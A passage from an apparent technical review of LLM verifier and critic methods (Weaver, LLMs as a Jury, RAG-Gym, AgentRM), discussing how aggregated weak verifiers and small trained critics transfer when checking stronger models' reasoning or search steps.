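Weaver achieved most of the possible gain, while simple averaging barely helped. But Kohli found that weighting judges by accuracy made little difference. One likely reason is that Kohli's judges were similarly accurate (64% to 72% on the main dataset), while the success rates of Weaver's verifiers differed by up to 37.5 points. Adding more verifiers to Weaver brought diminishing gains, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

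The researchers also trained a critic with 400 million parameters on Weaver's combined scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and used 99.97% less computation for checking. This resembles RAG-Gym's approach, except that the labels came from a panel instead of GPT-4o.

Weaver only partly solves the problem of strong actors. In the main experiments, the actor was a Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters, and the largest verifiers were about as large as the actor. The results therefore don't show whether many weak verifiers can catch the errors of a much stronger model. If all the verifiers miss the same subtle errors, no way of weighting their scores will reveal those mistakes.

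In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), models from several families each solve the problem once, without seeing the candidate answers, and the method selects the answer that most of them reach. On seven benchmarks, this worked better than having one model check the candidates. When a model scored its own candidates, it achieved about 0% of the possible gain. A search agent could use this method for its final answer, but not easily for its queries, because several differently worded queries can be equally good.

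### What to expect from a critic trained on a weaker actor

These studies suggest that if a critic is trained on a weak open model's steps and then used to check a strong closed model's, it will still recognise most good steps but miss more of the bad ones, because fewer of the bad steps will be obviously vague or repetitive.

An invented example shows how much a critic's accuracy could depend on the model it checks. Suppose that in every hundred queries, the weak actor writes 40 bad ones, 32 with an obvious flaw, and the strong actor writes 15 bad ones, 3 with an obvious flaw. A critic that catches every obvious flaw and no others would catch 80% of the weak actor's bad queries and 20% of the strong actor's.

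Using a critic from a different model family could offset some of this loss, because a critic built on Llama may not share the blind spots of a closed model from another developer. In RAG-Gym, however, the critic may have inherited blind spots that GPT-4o shares with GPT-4o-mini. A different family also helps only if the critic can recognise the mistake, and a small critic trained on simpler mistakes may not be able to.

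Among the transfer results, GPT-4o-mini's smaller gain fits the prediction, but AgentRM's critic helped a stronger Llama model more than the one it was trained on. Mistakes in AgentRM's simulated tasks may be easier to detect, because a wrong command often fails visibly, however well the actor explains it.

These predictions also depend on how the agent uses the critic. Both large studies measured decisions to accept or reject an answer, while RAG-Gym's critic only has to rank a good action first. But if the critic scores the strong actor's bad queries as highly as its useful ones, ranking them will be no better than choosing at random.
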